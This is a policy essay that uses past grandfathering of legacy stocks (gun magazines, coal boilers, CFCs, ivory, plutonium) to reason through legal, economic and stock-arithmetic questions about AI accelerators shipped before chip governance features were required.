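# Grandfathered Legacy Stocks in Past Technology Control Regimes, and What They Imply for AI Chips Already Shipped

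## Legacy stocks and the ways rules have treated them

When a government restricts a technology, some of it is usually already in people's hands. On 13 September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture, transfer and possession of most ammunition magazines that hold more than ten rounds, along with a group of semi-automatic guns known as assault weapons. Congress exempted magazines made before that date, so owners could keep or sell them. Koper, Woods and Roth (2004), in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, a study for the research arm of the US Department of Justice, knew of no precise count of these magazines and relied on gun-industry sources, who put the number at 25 million or more as of 1995. A national survey for 1994 also arrived at about 25 million, but it counted guns that came with magazines of ten rounds or more, so its figure includes ten-round magazines,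 which stayed legal, and leaves out any spare magazines.

The ban had a ten-year term. In June 2004, Koper and colleagues wrote that the exemption had ensured that the law's effects would come "only gradually", and that the full effects might still be several years away. The ban expired on 13 September 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* (2004).

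### Terms

Legacy stock consists of items made or acquired before a restriction took effect that remain usable afterwards, such as the magazines of 1994. Grandfathering exempts such items, or the people who hold them, from all or part of the new rule. Economists treat it as a form of "vintage-differentiated regulation", in which the standard an item must meet depends on its age. *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) describes the common version, in which units from before a set date are either exempt from the new standard or face a weaker one.

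Lawmakers can tie that cut-off date to manufacture, purchase or registration, and the choice decides what counts as old. Congress tied the magazine exemption to manufacture, so a magazine that had sat in a foreign warehouse since 1990 could legally enter the American market in 1999, and importers brought in millions this way. A cut-off based on purchase inside the United States would have kept them out. Cut-off dates also encourage buying ahead, which means extra purchases or production between the first sign of a restriction and its start.

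Passing off means selling newly made or newly acquired goods as exempt old ones. It is profitable when the old item is legal, the new one is not, and neither buyer nor inspector can easily tell them apart. The surface of an ivory carving does not show when the elephant died, and recycled refrigerant can be chemically identical to new refrigerant.

Attrition is the loss of legacy items through wear, breakage, consumption, export or destruction. Its pace depends heavily on the item. Old machines leak refrigerant and need refilling, while a tusk in a dry storeroom can last for centuries.

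### Stock and flow

A stock is an amount at one moment, and a flow is an amount per unit of time, such as a year. The number of legacy items next year equals this year's number, plus any items that join the exempt stock in between, minus attrition. A ban on new supply can cut the additions at once, because factories stop production and shops clear their shelves, but it does not by itself remove the items people already own. Suppose, for illustration, that owners lose or break 2 per cent of the items each year. A ban that stops all additions from the first day would then leave 98 per cent of the stock in place a year later.

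In practice, additions to the exempt stock seldom stop completely. Imports of old items can increase the stock within a country even though the world total is fixed, as happened with the magazines. Sellers also add to it by passing off new goods as old, and the false description makes these additions harder to see.

The choice between counting legacy items and measuring their share of all items in use also matters. The count falls only through attrition, while the share can fall much faster because each new compliant item dilutes it. The share is often more useful for car exhaust, where the aim is a cleaner average across the fleet. It is less useful for magazines, because a thirty-round magazine from 1993 still gives a gunman thirty rounds in 2004, however many ten-round magazines shops have sold since.

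### The choices open to a rule-maker

Full exemption, as with the magazines, is the simplest treatment. Governments and treaty bodies have tried at least six others, sometimes in combination.

| Treatment | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Holders may keep, use and sell old items with no further duty | US magazines from before 13 September 1994 |
| Exemption with registration | Holders may keep old items that appear on an official list; a closed register is a list that takes no new entries | Machine guns in US civilian hands, where the register closed to new civilian guns in May 1986 |
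| Servicing exemption | Suppliers may go on providing a restricted material so that old equipment keeps running | Recycled or stockpiled chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, for old refrigerators and car air conditioners |
| Controlled sale | Authorities let a fixed quantity of old stock go to approved buyers | The 2008 sale of ivory from four southern African governments to China and Japan under CITES, the wildlife trade treaty |
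| Compulsory retrofit | Owners must add a required feature to items already in use, or stop using them in some settings | Position-broadcasting equipment, which most aircraft in busy US airspace have had to carry since January 2020, whatever their age |
| Compulsory buyback | The state bans possession and pays for what people hand in | Australia's collection of semi-automatic rifles and shotguns in 1996 and 1997 |
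| Declaration with inspection | The holder lists everything it has and inspectors check the list | South Africa's nuclear material, after the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 |

A small drafting change can move a law from one row to another. The American bill of 1994 at one stage required later sales of the exempt assault weapons to be registered. Legislators removed this requirement, one of several changes that Koper and colleagues say broadened support for the bill. Registration would have given the authorities some record of where the exempt guns went each time they were sold. Without it, a gun lawfully owned in 1994 could pass through several private owners with no federal record of its exemption.

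The treatments differ in how much the authorities need to know. A full exemption does not require them to know who holds what. A buyback depends on holders coming forward, so the government learns only about the items they bring in. A retrofit requires a way to tell which items have the new feature and a consequence for those that lack it, which for aircraft is losing access to the airspace. With declarations, the authorities also need to know whether the list is complete. An inspector can confirm every entry on a list and still learn little about a storeroom that the list omits.

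### Chips already sold

The same problem now arises with AI accelerators, chips designed for the heavy parallel computation needed to train and run AI models. A governance feature is a function in such a chip or its firmware that lets an outside party check or limit the chip's location or use. If a government requires these features from a certain date, accelerators sold before then become legacy stock.

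*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes location verification, in which a chip answers signals from servers in known places and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from them. Another feature, offline licensing, slows the chip down or turns it off once it has used up the work its licence allows. CNAS also pointed out that many chips on the market already contain some of the security functions these features could build on, so at least a partial retrofit may be possible.

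Whether a feature can be added to chips already shipped depends on whether it needs new hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts twenty mechanisms by feasibility, and classes software-based location tracking as near-term and hardware off-switches as still in research and development. Nvidia has built location-tracking software. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, it was to come first to Blackwell chips, which have more functions for attestation (a chip's verifiable proof of its own identity and state) than the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Nvidia was examining options for the older chips. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reported that the software is optional and that operators have to install it themselves. Features that need new hardware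 arrive more slowly because, according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), the hardware takes years to design and make, and new accelerators take longer still to displace old ones.

One legislative proposal bases its cut-off on when a chip moves rather than when it was made. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed that within a year of enactment the US Commerce Department should require a security mechanism on data-centre AI chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. An old chip that stays in its rack abroad would seem to face no new requirement until its owner passes it on, although a separate clause would let the department verify the location of chips already abroad. The text does not direct the department to cover chips inside the United States or to demand physical changes to hardware for location checks.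 The permitted mechanisms include on-site audits, attestations by a trusted company and software location checks, so the provision allows inspection, declaration and retrofit as alternatives. In November 2026 senators were considering three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act, for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

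Some writers on AI policy already use the historical comparison. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) accepts that chips without attestation will run for years outside any hardware regime, and calls this "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one". Gomes argues that the phase-outs of CFCs and leaded petrol also tolerated long transitions, and that the ungoverned fraction of chips will shrink as new ones arrive. This argument does not address what the remaining old chips could do in absolute terms, and it assumes that the earlier phase-outs went smoothly enough to serve as models.

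### What kind of evidence exists

The effects of exempting legacy stocks are hard to isolate because none of these governments chose at random which owners could keep their old items, and restrictions tend to arrive alongside other changes. For instance, American gun crime fell steeply from the early 1990s, and in the same decade the federal government introduced background checks for gun buyers and reformed dealer licensing. Any estimate of the magazine exemption's effect has to account for all of these changes.

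Stavins argues from standard investment theory that exempting old plant slows its replacement, but the theory alone does not give the size of the delay in a particular industry. Measuring the size of such effects requires records, which were mostly made for other purposes. Prices reflect demand as well as supply, so a jump before a ban may mean real scarcity or only the fear of it. Police data cover only the guns that officers recover, in places that keep usable files; Koper and colleagues had data on crimes with large magazines from four cities. Estimates from around 1990 put privately owned assault weapons at about a million, but they predate the 1994 law's list of covered weapons and may not match it.

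Registers give precise records of the items that owners registered but omit all others. Customs cases are also an incomplete measure, because the number of seizures depends on how hard officers look as well as on how much smugglers carry. Measurements of CFCs in the air avoid that problem, since they detect the gas whether or not anyone declared it. But they can't distinguish CFCs that leaked from an old refrigerator from those emitted by an illegal new factory, so researchers need other evidence to learn much about legacy equipment from them.

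Trade figures can show buying ahead of a rule, though customs categories are often broad and a surge may be ordinary growth. Natural experiments compare places or periods that a rule affected with others that it did not. They are the closest this field comes to a controlled trial, but they fail if something else changed in the same place at the same time. Radiocarbon dating is an unusually direct way to check whether new ivory is being passed off as old, because it can show roughly when the animal died. However, laboratories often test seized tusks, which may not resemble the ivory that sells undetected.

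A gun buyback records exactly how many guns the state bought, but not how many their owners kept. Researchers then turn to death statistics, but the numbers can be small and deaths may already have been rising or falling before the buyback began. Nuclear inspectors can reconstruct the past more fully than anyone else. They use a plant's operating records and physical traces to estimate how much material it should have produced, then compare that estimate with the declared amount. This requires access to the plant and its records, and at a large plant the margin of error alone can exceed the amount needed for one weapon.

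The main sources on computers under earlier export controls are policy studies and government audits. Auditors can establish whether an agency followed its own procedures and whether a machine was at its licensed location on the day they visited. It is much harder for them to find out what the owner ran on it before the visit. Estimates of an accelerator's useful life have a different weakness, because they depend on assumptions about future prices, electricity costs and software.

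## Legal and economic theory: why rules exempt what already exists

Someone who lawfully buys a machine or a gun relies on the rules in force at the time. If the state later bans it, the owner bears a loss that no amount of care could have prevented, while the public gets the benefit. In *Trading Grandfathered Air*, Potts gives the usual pollution-law version of this argument, that nobody can expect a factory owner to forecast changes in social norms, science and regulation. Exemptions also have a practical purpose, because investors will put less money into equipment that takes decades to pay for itself if they fear that a new rule could make it worthless.

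Owners have a weaker claim to fairness when they could see the restriction coming, since anyone who bought after the bill appeared took a risk. Newcomers can also complain of unfairness. Stavins (2005) points out in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* that firms facing the stricter standard will hardly regard an uneven playing field as fair.

Cost is a separate argument for exempting existing units. It usually costs less to build a feature into a new unit than to add it to an old one, and an old unit has fewer years left in which to earn the money back. Suppose a filter adds $200,000 to the price of a new boiler that will last twenty years, or $10,000 a year ignoring interest. Fitting the same filter to an old boiler costs $300,000 because the building has no room for it. If the old boiler has four years left, that is $75,000 a year.

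Exempting existing goods also makes a rule easier to enforce, because it then binds manufacturers and importers, who are few and keep records, rather than every owner. The police may have no idea who the owners are, and if most owners ignore a rule that covers them, the state must either prosecute large numbers of otherwise law-abiding people or tolerate open disobedience. However, a ban without exceptions may be simpler to police where sellers can pass off new goods as old.

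Legislators also have political reasons to exempt existing equipment. Current owners know who they are and what a rule would cost them, whereas future buyers do not. Stavins cites the California car owners who fought off a requirement in the 1960s to retrofit their cars with emission controls. Established firms may welcome strict standards for new plants, because the extra cost keeps competitors out and holds prices up. Environmental groups often support the same standards as a sign of progress. Legislators can therefore please both groups by applying strict standards only to new plants.

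### What American law requires

The US Constitution protects lawfully bought items less than owners sometimes assume. It forbids laws that punish acts that were legal when committed, but someone who keeps an item after a ban takes effect is breaking the law in the present. The Supreme Court took this view in Samuels v. McCurdy (1925), when it let Georgia seize liquor that a man had bought lawfully, for his own use, before the state banned possession. Judges presume that a statute does not apply to past events, but under Landgraf v. USI Film Products (1994), Congress can overcome that presumption by making its intention clear.

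The more serious obstacle is the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Andrus v. Allard (1979) is the leading case on goods that predate a ban. The plaintiffs dealt in Native American artefacts, some of which contained feathers from eagles and other birds killed before federal law protected them. The law on eagles let owners keep and transport these old feathers but not sell them, and federal regulations also banned the sale of old feathers from other protected birds. The dealers argued that Congress could not have meant to ban sales of old stock and that, if it had, the government owed them compensation.

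The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. On the statute, Justice Brennan reasoned that Congress could fairly worry about evasion, because nobody could reliably tell a feather's age and a seller could easily pass off a new one as old. On compensation, he described ownership as a bundle of rights and held that losing one of them, the right to sell, was not a taking. The dealers could still keep the artefacts, give them away or leave them to their heirs, and perhaps charge the public to see them.

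Andrus did not decide what happens when a law forbids possession itself. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), a case about raisin growers who had to hand part of their crop to the government, the Court held that the physical seizure of personal property requires payment just as the seizure of land does. Gun owners have since argued that a possession ban amounts to the same thing. The federal appeals courts have mostly disagreed:

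- In Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan (2020), the Fourth Circuit upheld a state ban on bump stocks, which make a semi-automatic rifle fire faster, and on similar devices. Maryland had not taken the devices for itself or given them to anyone else, so the court found no taking of the kind in Horne.
- In Duncan v. Bonta (2021), the Ninth Circuit upheld California's ban on possessing large-capacity magazines, which covered old ones. Owners could alter them, sell them to a dealer or move them out of the state. A trial judge had sided with the owners, and in 2022 the Supreme Court set the appeal ruling aside for reconsideration under its new test for gun laws.
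- In McCutchen v. United States (2021), the Federal Circuit refused compensation for bump stocks that a federal rule had required owners to destroy or surrender. It reasoned that federal law already banned machine guns, so the owners had never had a secure right to keep them. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided in Garland v. Cargill that bump stocks are not machine guns, which undercuts that reasoning.

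An American legislature can therefore usually ban the sale of old goods without compensating their owners. It can often ban possession too, although the Supreme Court has not settled the point. Lawmakers who want to avoid years of litigation may still prefer to exempt existing goods, or to compensate owners as Australia did for guns in 1996.

### Why exempt units last longer

Stavins builds the economic case against exemptions from a simple model of replacement. A firm buys a machine that costs M and keeps it for T years. Each year the machine brings in net revenue NR, and its upkeep cost C(t) rises with age. With an interest rate of r, the purchase is worthwhile if

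∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt ≥ M

The machine's yearly profits, discounted to the present, must at least cover its price. Competition pushes the profit on the last machine down to zero, and the owner should then run each machine until its yearly upkeep equals its yearly revenue, C(T) = NR.

Suppose the government sets a stricter standard for new machines only, so M goes up. At the old level of revenue, nobody would buy a new machine. Firms build fewer, the product becomes scarcer, and its price rises until NR covers the higher M. Owners of exempt machines also receive the higher price, so their machines stay profitable at higher repair costs, and T increases.

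The boiler from the earlier example shows how large this effect could be. A new boiler without a filter costs $500,000, or $25,000 a year over twenty years. Running it costs another $15,000 a year, for a yearly total of $40,000. The old boiler costs $30,000 to run and repair this year and $2,500 more each following year, so it reaches $40,000 after four years, and the owner replaces it then. A rule that requires filters on new boilers adds $10,000 a year for the filter and $5,000 a year to run it, raising the new boiler's yearly total to $55,000. The old boiler reaches that cost only after ten years, so the owner keeps repairing it for six more years.

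Pollution can rise as a result. Suppose the old boiler emits 10 tonnes a year, a new one without a filter 6 tonnes, and a new one with a filter 1 tonne. Without the rule, the owner replaces the old boiler after four years, and emissions over ten years total 76 tonnes (four years at 10 and six at 6). With the rule and the exemption, the owner keeps the old boiler for all ten years, and the total is 100 tonnes. The owner then installs the clean boiler and emits 5 tonnes a year less than without the rule, so it takes nearly five more years to make up the 24-tonne difference. If the exemption had expired after four years, the ten-year total would have been 46 tonnes.

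Exempt units also tend to run for more hours. A company with several plants meets demand from the ones that are cheapest to run first. If a new plant costs $20 per megawatt-hour to run and an old one costs $22, the new plant runs more. If pollution controls raise the new plant's running cost to $24 and the old plant is exempt, the old plant runs more, even though it pollutes more.

Stavins reports evidence that the perverse effect is real but temporary for cars. An owner scraps a broken car when the repair would cost more than the difference between the car's value in working order and its scrap value. Stricter standards raise the price of new cars, so buyers turn to used ones, and the higher price of used cars makes more repairs worthwhile. Howard Gruenspecht, an economist who modelled the 1981 US emission standards, estimated that they cut new-car sales by 2 to 5 per cent over five years.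 Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 per cent higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, but 4.5 per cent lower by 1990.

### The test on coal boilers

Economists have tested the theory mainly on coal-fired power stations, which last much longer than cars. In 1977 Congress created New Source Review, a permit programme for new plants and for old ones that undergo major changes. In practice, it required large new coal boilers to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. Potts explains that federal emission standards depended on when construction of a boiler began. Boilers begun before 1971 faced no federal standard unless their owners modified them significantly. Those begun from 1971 to 1978 could usually comply by burning low-sulphur coal, and those begun after 1978 generally needed scrubbers.

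Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in a preliminary draft titled *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, studied when American coal, oil and gas units retired between 1981 and 2002. They compared counties that had failed federal air-quality standards, where new plants faced costlier controls, with other counties. Units in counties that failed the ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as comparable units elsewhere. This appears to contradict the theory, but a replacement could be built in another county. Where many other counties in the state had also failed, leaving few cheaper sites, old units in failing counties stayed open longer.

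Bushnell and Wolfram call this suggestive evidence, which seems right. New coal boilers needed scrubbers almost everywhere, so for coal, costs differed little between counties. Counties with dirty air also differ from others in ways that affect plant retirements. For instance, the owner of a closed plant there could sell its emission rights to another business.

Bushnell and Wolfram also tested how the exemption affected upkeep. An exempt plant lost its exemption if it made a major modification but not if it did routine maintenance, and the line between the two was unclear. In November 1999 the federal government sued seven utilities and the Tennessee Valley Authority over work that went back 15 to 20 years. To measure the effect, they compared coal plants without scrubbers, which had a lot to lose from such a suit, with plants that already had them. Between 1998 and 2002 the plants at risk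 cut capital spending more than the others did. Bushnell and Wolfram found little change in operating and maintenance spending and, despite the industry's warnings, no loss of fuel efficiency.

*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct estimates. It found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, which implies a fall from about 4 per cent to 1.6 per cent. If those rates stayed constant, about 85 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running after ten years, compared with about 66 without the exemption. Exempt boilers also ran for around 1,150 more hours a year, or about 48 days.

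An earlier working paper, *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), describes the data and method. The team assembled records on 1,238 boilers at 429 plants from 1985 to 2017, including 542 retirements, and built a new dataset of state sulphur rules. They compared exempt and non-exempt boilers, adjusting for age, size, state rules, the price of emission permits and the sulphur content of the coal. The estimated effects on retirement and running hours were smaller than the later estimates, at 1.5 percentage points and 787 hours. The working paper also found that exempt boilers released 2.05 pounds more sulphur dioxide per megawatt of capacity for each hour they ran, or about 205 pounds more an hour for a 100-megawatt boiler.

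These results depend heavily on the adjustments. In the raw data, exempt boilers ran less and retired more often, as expected of older, smaller machines. Because exemption depended on the date of construction, its effect is hard to separate from that of age. The rules for industrial boilers started later than those for utilities, so some boilers of similar age had different status, which helped the team somewhat in separating the two effects. When the team kept only boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, the effects were in the same direction but smaller. The team also left out Ohio and Pennsylvania, two big coal states, because their rules were too hard to match to individual plants.

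The cost to society is much less certain than the effect on retirement. The working paper put the damage from extra sulphur dioxide at $65 billion for 1998 alone. The published article gives a figure of up to $2.5 billion a year, which it describes as conservative. Both estimates leave out other pollutants.

According to court documents that Bialek and colleagues cite, a Duke Energy representative admitted that some of the company's exempt plants were often or always out of service by the late 1980s. Instead of scrapping the plants, the company replaced or redesigned boiler parts between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

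Not every industry shows the pattern. The economist Arik Levinson found no significant link between exemptions and the age of factories in commercial printing or paint manufacturing. Scrubbers are unusually expensive, which may be why the effect is easier to find in power stations.

### Could Congress have done otherwise?

The exemption kept old boilers running, but Congress may have had no better option. *Struggling for Context* (Oren 2016) defends the decision Congress made in 1970, when it first set national standards for new plants but not for existing ones. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the work on the bill, chaired only a subcommittee. The chairmen of the full Senate committee and the responsible House committee both came from West Virginia, a coal state. Oren finds it hard to imagine either accepting controls on existing coal plants.

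Congress also expected other rules to deal with the old plants. States had to meet national health standards for air quality within three years, if necessary by forcing existing plants to clean up or close. Oren adds that lawmakers could not have known how much the exemption would matter. Utilities were switching from coal to oil and planning nuclear plants, the industry still dismissed scrubbers as infeasible, and few people understood that sulphur from the Midwest could damage the Northeast. The 1973 oil embargo and the troubles of nuclear power then kept old coal plants in use, which few had predicted.

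*Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016) is a panel debate about the same history. William Bumpers, a lawyer who represented about eight ageing coal plants, thought immediate controls on every major source would have been politically impossible and economically foolish. Many uncontrolled plants were not causing breaches of the air standards, so controls there would have achieved little. Others were too small and inefficient to justify the expense. Bumpers said scrubbers for a 600-megawatt plant cost $500 million, which an owner is unlikely to recover on a plant near the end of its life.

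Jack Lienke, who had written a book against the exemption with Richard Revesz, replied that Congress did regulate existing polluters in the Clean Water Act of 1972. That law began with a lenient standard for old sources and tightened it later. Oren doubts the comparison, because existing water polluters were already under a federal permit system. He adds that an agency may not act on a mandate. The same law told the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for power-station cooling intakes, and the agency did not do so until 2004.

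The critics proposed a temporary exemption rather than equal treatment from the first day. Revesz suggested exempting old plants for the useful life they had left when the law passed, or tying the exemption to the period over which owners write off the investment. This answers the objection about cost fairly well, since nobody would have to fit a scrubber to a plant with four years of useful life left. It is harder to say whether the proposal could have passed. An expiry date would have burdened existing owners less than an immediate duty, but they would still have had a reason to oppose it, and years to lobby for an extension.

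### Cheap and portable goods

Stavins expects exemptions to delay replacement most where goods naturally last a long time and new versions are much cleaner than old ones. Magazines last a long time, but otherwise they fit the model poorly. They need little upkeep, so owners don't face rising repair bills that would force them to choose between old and new. An owner can also buy a ten-round magazine and keep the thirty-round one. Since owners were not going to retire their old magazines anyway, the exemption can hardly delay their retirement.

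Its effect should appear in the price instead. A ban on new items of the old type leaves buyers no new legal substitute that does the same job, so the exempt items gain value if demand holds up. Owners then have more reason to repair them. Under the scrapping rule for cars, an owner would not spend $30 to repair a device worth $20, but would if its price rose to $60.

Portability also matters. A boiler's exemption is useful only where the boiler stands, and inspectors know where that is. A magazine keeps its exemption wherever it goes, so a high price can draw old stock from attics and foreign warehouses to the people who most want it. A high price also rewards passing off new magazines as exempt ones and stocking up before the cut-off. Bialek and colleagues thought it unlikely that utilities had rushed to start boilers before the 1978 cut-off, because a coal plant needs so much capital and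 so many approvals. A magazine factory can increase output before a cut-off by adding a night shift. For cheap goods, the theory therefore gives more reason to worry about additions to the exempt stock than about slow replacement, but it does not predict how large those additions will be.

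## Stock arithmetic: how long old items go on mattering

How long exempt boilers or magazines go on mattering depends mainly on two rates: how fast old items disappear, and how fast the whole stock grows. Let s be the fraction of legacy items that survive each year, and g the factor by which the total number of items, old and new, grows each year. If the stock consists of N items on the day a ban starts, all of them exempt, then after t years

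legacy items left = N × sᵗ

all items in use = N × gᵗ

legacy share = (s/g)ᵗ

If 2 per cent of old items disappear each year (s = 0.98) and the total stock grows by 3 per cent a year (g = 1.03), as might happen with a durable good in a slow market, old items still make up about 61 per cent of the stock after ten years. In a fast market, where 10 per cent of old items disappear each year (s = 0.90) and the total multiplies by 2.5 each year (g = 2.5), their share falls to about 5 per cent after three years.

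Growth causes nearly all of the drop in the fast market. Even if no old item ever broke, the share would be 6.4 per cent after three years, because the total would be almost 16 times as large.

### How old items lose importance

An old item can come to matter less in four ways. It may break. It may be used up, as when a refrigerator leaks its refrigerant or a reactor burns enriched uranium. It may become obsolete, meaning that it still works but nobody wants it for the job any more. Or it may be diluted, meaning that newer items outnumber it.

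Breakage and consumption both lower s, usually permanently. Obsolescence depends on the job and on what else is for sale. The research group Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between an AI chip's release and its last use in training leading models, but a chip no longer used for that can still do other work. An owner may also discard a working machine only because a better one is available. A ban on the better machine gives the owner a reason to keep the old one, so disposal rates in an open market probably overstate how fast items would disappear under a restriction.

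Dilution reduces the old items' share but does not remove them. In the fast market, 73 per cent of them still exist after three years, when their share is about 5 per cent.

### Share and absolute amount

American guns illustrate how old items can lose share much faster than they disappear. *The Stock and Flow of U.S. Firearms* (Azrael, Hepburn and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the civilian stock grew from about 192 million in the mid-1990s to 265 million in 2015, or around 1.5 per cent a year. If 1 per cent of the older guns disappeared each year, about 155 million would have been left in 2015. Their number would have fallen by only 19 per cent, while their share of all guns fell from 100 to 59 per cent.

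The absolute amount matters most when a fixed quantity is enough to do harm, and nuclear material is the clearest case. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) lists this as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

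*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), estimates that the world had about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. That is about 71,000 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each, and destroying 99.9 per cent of it would still leave about 71. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) reports that declared civilian plutonium, which is part of this stock, rose by about 5 tonnes in 2024, to about 379 tonnes. Eight kilograms is 0.002 per cent of the civilian total, and it would be just as dangerous if that total doubled and the percentage halved.

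The threshold is partly a convention. Moore stresses that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a weapon, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, so any change would be expensive and politically difficult.

If Q is the amount that is enough to do harm, the legacy stock stays above it for

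t = ln(N/Q) ÷ (−ln s)

years. Growth in newer items does not appear in this formula. With 1,000 old items, of which 100 would be enough, the answer is about 22 years when s = 0.90 and 114 years when s = 0.98. In the fast market the legacy share would by then have been below 5 per cent for about 19 years. The formula does assume that somebody could gather all the surviving items in one place. That is realistic for a government's plutonium, but much less so for magazines in millions of homes, where one magazine in the wrong hands may already be enough.

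### How durable the items are

Nobody has measured how many American guns break or vanish each year. The usual figure of 1 per cent comes from the economist Philip Cook, who tried to count the country's guns in the early 1990s. Cook told the gun news site The Trace (2023) that 1 per cent was a conservative "what if" figure, and that the true rate was above zero but unlikely to be as high as 5 per cent. Assuming 1 per cent did give a total that agreed with what gun owners reported in surveys. Deborah Azrael, who ran a later survey, thinks it is an open question whether the figure still makes sense now that so many of the guns are new.

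In an earlier article, The Trace (2021) guessed that fewer than 500,000 of about 393 million guns leave circulation each year, or at most 0.13 per cent. It found no reliable estimate of breakage, and most of the losses it could count were thefts, which often move a gun to another owner. After fifty years, 61 per cent of the guns would remain at Cook's guessed rate, compared with about 94 per cent at this lower one.

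Even the size of the stock is uncertain. The figure of 393 million is a 2018 estimate from the Small Arms Survey, a Swiss research project. It is 128 million higher than Azrael and colleagues' estimate for 2015. Production and imports averaged about 14 million guns a year in the late 2010s, so three years of sales explain only about a third of the difference.

Researchers know more about refrigerants, because the gas ends up in the air, where they can measure it. *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2022) uses "bank" for the gas still inside equipment. Its model treats leaks as attrition and the part of new production that goes into equipment as additions. Older engineering estimates of annual loss are 10 to 20 per cent for medium-lived uses, including unsealed refrigeration systems, and as little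 as 2 per cent for long-lived uses such as insulating foam.

The team treated these rates as starting guesses. They ran the model a million times with different leak rates and production figures, then gave more weight to the runs that best matched the concentrations in the air. For CFC-11, which is mostly in foam, they estimated a loss of about 3 per cent a year. The estimate fell to about 2 per cent when they assumed that owners dismantle equipment at a fixed age, so it depends partly on the model.

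The amount left in the bank is harder to estimate than the leak rate might suggest. One method subtracts total past emissions from total past production. If factories made 100 units and 90 have escaped, the bank is 10. If they actually made 105, it is 15, so a 5 per cent error in production becomes a 50 per cent error in the bank. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) found almost exactly this effect for CFC-11 in 2011.

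Radioactive decay hardly reduces stocks of nuclear weapons material, although its rate is the best measured of all. OSHA's *Common Radioactive Isotopes*, a table from the US workplace safety agency, gives plutonium-239 a half-life of 24,110 years and uranium-235 one of 700 million years. A store of plutonium-239 therefore loses about 0.3 per cent in a century.

A finished weapon part may wear out sooner, because each atom that decays damages the metal around it. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded that the first stages of most American weapons would last at least 100 years (Liang 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*). JASON's newer assessment, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), found gradual changes in the metal but none that cast doubt on how the weapons would perform today. Even a worn-out part would still contain nearly all its plutonium,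 which a state could purify and recast.

Weapons material mostly leaves the stock when someone decides to use or dilute it. The United States puts some former weapons uranium into naval and research reactor fuel, and dilutes some other highly enriched uranium with less enriched uranium until it can no longer be used in weapons. IPFM puts the world stock of highly enriched uranium at about 1,240 tonnes, of which about 1,100 are in weapons or available for them.

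*Evolution of product lifespan and implications for environmental assessment and management* (Babbitt, Kahhat and colleagues, 2009) followed personal computers at a large American university from purchase to disposal. Their average life fell from 10.7 years in 1985 to 5.5 years in 2000. This was probably because better machines arrived faster, rather than because computers became less sturdy, which would make the figures a measure of obsolescence at one institution. Some of the discarded computers may well have kept working elsewhere.

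Ivory is the least documented. Museums hold carved elephant ivory from ancient Egypt, so the material can last for thousands of years, but we can't tell from the surviving pieces how many others were destroyed by fire, damp or carelessness.

| Item | Lifetime or yearly loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms, United States | 1% a year (Cook), or less than 0.13% (The Trace) | Both are guesses |
| Refrigerants and similar gases inside equipment | 10–20% a year in unsealed refrigeration; about 3% for CFC-11, mostly in foam (Lickley and colleagues) | Engineering estimate for refrigeration; inferred from air measurements for CFC-11 |
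| Ivory | Centuries or longer in dry storage; no yearly rate | Guess from surviving objects |
| Highly enriched uranium | Half-life of 700 million years for uranium-235 (OSHA) | Measured, but covers decay only; reactor use and dilution are policy choices |
| Plutonium | Half-life of 24,110 years for plutonium-239 (OSHA); at least 100 years for most weapon first stages (Liang) | Half-life measured; life of weapon parts is an expert estimate |
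| Personal computers | Average of 10.7 years in 1985 and 5.5 years in 2000 (Babbitt and colleagues) | Measured at one university; time to disposal, not to failure |

### What the simple model leaves out

The model treats s as constant, but most machines fail more often as they age. Cars provide the best figures, because owners have to register them. Jacobsen and van Benthem's *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* used American registrations to calculate the fraction of cars that disappeared at each age. The rate rose from 1.6 per cent for two-year-old cars to 14.5 per cent for nineteen-year-old ones. Compounding the paper's yearly rates implies that about 77 per cent of one-year-old cars would still be registered ten years later, and 31 per cent would reach the age of nineteen. A constant loss of 6.3 per cent a year also leaves 31 per cent at nineteen, but only 52 per cent after the first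 ten years. A constant rate can therefore make a fairly new legacy stock seem to shrink much sooner than it will.

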